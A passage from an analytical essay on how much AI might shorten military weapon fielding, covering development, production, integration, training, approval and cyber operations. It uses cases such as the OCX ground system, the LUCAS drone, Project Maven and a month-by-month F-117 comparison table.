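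Software can take as long as hardware. The Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) is meant to control the newer GPS satellites from the ground. It spent more than 13 years in development and cost over $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended in late 2025 that it be cancelled. Using AI to write the software might have saved years. But GAO had warned in 2019 that the programme was not acting on its users' feedback, so problems were accumulating. AI would also have had to find out what those users needed, and the Air Force would have had to let it change the plan.

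New hardware is harder to speed up. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had a faster route for new weapons, which programmes are meant to complete within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes on that route had started with several immature technologies. Engineers usually improve an immature sensor or engine by building one, finding out how it fails and building another. AI could reduce the number of attempts, but each one would still take time to build and test.

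Simulation could replace some of those tests. The engineers behind the GBU-28 bunker bomb relied on it in 1991, when they had time for only one test drop. In January 2026 the Pentagon started a simulation project called Ender's Foundry. But few of the programmes GAO reviewed had built a digital twin, a computer model that engineers update with data from the real weapon, and few had tested a complete digital prototype. These tools could clearly save time, but they don't need advanced AI, and most programmes still haven't adopted them.

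A simulation also includes only what its programmers know, and they rarely know how an enemy will respond. The Army's Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by GPS, worked well when Ukraine first used it against Russia. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell's hit rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks as Russian troops learned to jam it.

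Cheap drones are easier to test because testers can afford to lose them, but an early test can still be undemanding. In January 2026 troops in Florida sent four small drones, some of them carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks, according to the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for defence contractors. Like the parked tanks in the last Assault Breaker test, these targets couldn't jam a signal or shoot back.

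### Production

The Pentagon's Replicator programme tried to produce drones quickly without waiting for new technology. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched it in August 2023 to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who said only hundreds had arrived by the deadline.

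That official was probably T.S. Allen, who had run the programme. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that he said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" by the time he left in early summer, so the final total may be somewhat higher. Allen also said that thousands more were on contract, so the Pentagon had found companies to build the drones but did not yet have most of them. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, also describes technical faults and trouble integrating the systems.

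The optimistic case is that AI will change how factories work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, make this case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They estimate that such an economy could double in size about once a year with today's physical technology, and they expect it to double much faster with later technology.

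Lockheed took eight years to deliver all 59 F-117s, at about seven a year. If it had built seven in the first year and doubled its output every year after that, it would have delivered 49 in three years and the last ten early in the fourth, finishing in less than half the time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between making progress in AI itself, building products with it, and using those products. They think the last step takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Their main example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around electric power.

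The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI will have to fit into existing organisations. Hadshar and Davidson imagine AI that could design and run new factories instead of waiting for old ones to adapt. Those factories would still need land, electricity, machine tools and raw materials, and people control access to all of these. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and a government that feared losing a war could override many of the obstacles they describe, as governments did in the Second World War.

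No robot economy has yet tested either side's argument, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from ordinary factories. The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a drone that crashes into its target and explodes, was first used in combat in February 2026. Its mass production was still only planned in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Stone, Jeans and Roulette report for Reuters that the government owns the design, so it can hire several manufacturers at once. Hiring several manufacturers is a useful way to raise output that doesn't require AI.

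### Integration with existing forces

A new weapon has to work with a force's existing radios, computers and supply system. AI could write the software that connects incompatible systems, which might otherwise take engineers years. It could also sort thousands of sensor reports before the targets move, which BETA's computers were too slow to do in 1981.

Project Maven is the best test so far, because it was an AI project from the beginning. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to have software search drone video for possible threats. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the system that grew out of Maven had helped American forces attack about 13,000 targets in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. He claims that Maven and a related data system cut targeting times "from days into seconds", but elsewhere in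 the statement he says the time needed to coordinate targets fell from weeks to hours. He may be describing different parts of the process.

These are the department's claims about its own system, and the number of targets attacked doesn't show how many were the right ones. Stanley's account of the delays is more convincing because it is less flattering. He says that software that recognised objects well was not enough while analysts were still switching between eight unconnected screens. Maven improved once its engineers worked alongside the users and built tools around how those users made decisions. Nine years after the project began, the Pentagon was still turning it into a programme of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

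Developers can work much faster on a small task. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a team that built an AI agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. The team's leader says the agent cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, but he relies on trained soldiers to spread such tools to other units.

LUCAS shows how software can relieve this problem. Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* (2026) reports that Shield AI won a contract in May to add swarming software to the drone and planned to demonstrate it later in the year. The military had sent LUCAS into combat before that software was ready, much as the Army sent ATACMS to the Gulf without its homing weapons. The Army needed another 11 years to add those weapons because engineers had to shrink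 and toughen a physical device. If the swarming software works on the existing drones, the military could install it on all of them quickly.

### Training and doctrine

Soldiers can start using an AI chatbot almost at once, because they already have computers. A senior official says that 80,000 Pentagon staff were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). That was about 43 per cent of the workforce. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department's own AI platform reached that weekly total in September.

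No physical weapon in the offset strategy spread nearly as fast. But the figures count everyone who used the platform, including people who may have used it only for minor tasks such as editing an email. In May, when the platform had 1.2 million users, Stanley reported that just over 30,000 staff had received training, or about one for every 40 users. Rogelberg also notes that nobody has established whether people produce good work with these tools.

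AI could also speed up combat training. Red Flag exercises let pilots practice the equivalent of their first ten combat missions in safety, and a good simulator could give them hundreds against an opponent that adapts. Uncrewed weapons would save even more time, since a force can copy a trained program onto every drone. This is probably the best reason to expect future forces to be ready sooner than the Army was in the 1980s.

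Even so, a force needs more than skilled operators. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center on Replicator points out that the services must change their doctrine, organisation, training and facilities before they can fully use a new system. Forecast International's *LUCAS* (2025) similarly notes that if the Pentagon buys 300,000 cheap drones as planned, units would have to learn to handle that many, and somebody would have to store, transport and replace them. AI can draft the new doctrine in an afternoon, but officers have to try it out with real units and learn when to trust it.

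The war in Ukraine has shortened this process more than any peacetime reform. Stanley says Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many of them for less than $1,000. Soldiers report what goes wrong, and small workshops change the next batch. When both sides learned to jam the radio links that control small drones, Russia began using drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unreels behind them, which jamming cannot affect. Russian troops were using many of these drones in 2024, and Ukrainian troops were using them widely by 2025.

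Two armies at war can field a new kind of drone in months with only modest help from AI. Neither has gained a lasting advantage from it, because the other side copies the drone or finds a countermeasure just as fast. If both sides adapted much faster, each advantage might be even shorter. But a country with superintelligence could gain a lasting advantage if it adapted much faster than an enemy without it.

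### Approval and budgets

Officials have pushed hardest on this stage. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026; the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) ordered that new AI models reach its staff within 30 days of public release. It gave seven priority projects six months to hold their first demonstrations. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any internal rule that the law does not require. The department wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, said it now treats testing and contracting delays as "operational risks", according to Air University.

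Much of the work at this stage is reading and writing documents, which AI is well suited to. Rogelberg reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards 2026) reports that the department is testing AI agents that would do part of the paperwork for approving new software. Stanley says his office now awards some contracts in as little as 45 days, where they used to take years, but he credits a faster process rather than AI.

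Saving staff hours also doesn't shorten the wait by the same amount. Five people can do 200 hours of work in a week, so Michael's example saves a lot of labour but perhaps only a few days. The long delays of the 1980s came from disagreements that faster paperwork would not have settled, such as the two-year argument over JSTARS. Congress still votes on the budget each year, and the new board has no power over that.

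AI might help people agree, for example by quickly showing what each option would cost. It might equally help each side produce better arguments for its own option.

GAO's figures do not yet show any benefit from the reforms, but it is too early to expect one. The Pentagon announced its main changes to weapons buying in November 2025, and GAO reviewed the programmes as they stood around January 2026. Workforce problems could make the reforms harder to carry out. Most programmes told GAO they had trouble with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing the staff who had left.

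### Cyber operations, which need no factory

Hacking requires almost no production stage. Once an AI system can break into computer networks, its owner can run thousands of copies on existing hardware. In the model described earlier, fielding time falls to weeks or less, so even a lead of a few months could give one country a full hacking force while its rival had none.

AI models are quickly getting better at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the government, reported in 2026 that the strongest could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks without a person directing each step. It ran some of these tests with the developer's safeguards switched off. A simulated network is easier to attack than a military one with alert defenders, but the results make Aschenbrenner's claim about hacking the most plausible part of his argument for a short lead.

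The effects of even a successful cyberattack may not last. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military relied on. Within days Ukraine was receiving terminals for another network, Starlink, and its army kept fighting. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and later built many more.

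In both cases the attackers were human and had a limited number of ways in. AI might find new weaknesses faster than a rival could repair them, and attack power, communications and air defences all at once. Even then, the victim would start repairing its systems within days. The attacker would have to use that time to destroy something that could not be replaced, which would usually require ordinary weapons. Nuclear command systems, which are among the most important targets, are also hard to reach because they are kept separate from the internet.

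A rival with weaker AI can also use it defensively, to search its own software for flaws with full access to the code, which the attacker often lacks. But the rival must then install the fixes on every machine, including old military equipment that nobody has updated for years, so the attacker probably has the advantage for a while.

The leading country's AI also depends on data centres, which a country losing a contest between computer programs could physically attack. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

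### A drone and a stealth aircraft compared

The LUCAS drone is the best recent example of fast fielding. The Pentagon displayed it in its courtyard in July 2025. LUCAS drones were at a base in the Middle East by late November, and CENTCOM, the American command for the region, announced its first squadron on 3 December (*U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East*, 2025). The Indiana National Guard's *Indiana Guard Innovation Accelerates Timeline for Combat Attack System* (2026) puts the time from display to combat at seven months.

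The Guard had helped to test the drone and was advertising its own success. The Guard's count also starts late, because LUCAS had flown before July. The Kyiv Post reports that, about two months before the display, the drone's maker had announced an award from the Pentagon's research office. The designers also copied an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, so they did not have to start from nothing.

The table compares LUCAS with the F-117, both as the Air Force acquired it and as it might have acquired it with AI. All times are in months, and those for the F-117 start from the first flight of its demonstrator, Have Blue, in December 1977.

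| Stage | LUCAS | F-117 | F-117 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and contract | 2 (assumed) | 11 (documented) | 2 (assumed) |
| Design and first aircraft | 12 (assumed) | 31 (documented) | 10 (assumed) |
| Testing and first deliveries | 4 (documented) | 14 (documented) | 7 (assumed) |
| Integration, training and first unit ready | 3 (documented) | 14 (documented) | 14 (assumed) |
| Building the rest of the force | 24 (assumed) | 81 (documented) | 24 (assumed) |
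| **Total** | **45** | **151** | **57** |

For LUCAS, we use the deployment to the Middle East as the date of the first deliveries, and its first use in combat as the date the first unit was ready. Only seven of the 45 months in its timeline are documented. The two years for building the rest of the drones are a guess at how long the Pentagon would need to buy tens of thousands.

The last column assumes that approval takes slightly longer than Stanley's best case, and that AI makes design three times faster and halves the testing before the first delivery. Preparing the first unit takes as long as before, because pilots have to wait for enough aircraft to train on. Production starts at seven aircraft a year and doubles every year, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest a robot economy might.

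Faster design alone would have saved little time on the F-117. Even if design had taken no time, the programme would still have needed 120 months. Shortening most of the stages would have cut the total to 57 months.

A lead would then mean many more aircraft than in the 1980s, when a one-year lead would have meant only about seven more F-117s. With output doubling every year, most of the aircraft would arrive near the end of production. When the leader received its 59th, a rival one year behind would have 26, leaving it short by 33 aircraft, or 56 per cent of the fleet. A rival three months behind would be short by 12, or about 20 per cent. Each rival would still complete its own fleet, one year or three months after the leader.

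These figures depend on the assumed speeds, especially the speed of production. If AI made the other time savings but output stayed at seven aircraft a year, the total would be 114 months, and a one-year lead would again amount to about seven aircraft.

A lead in drones like LUCAS would be worth less than their short fielding time suggests, because rivals could copy them. The American designers could copy the Shahed because it is simple and cheap, and a rival could copy LUCAS for the same reasons. A stealth aircraft is much harder to copy, but even with all the assumed help from AI, fielding it in full would take longer than the lead of a "year or two or three" that Aschenbrenner describes.
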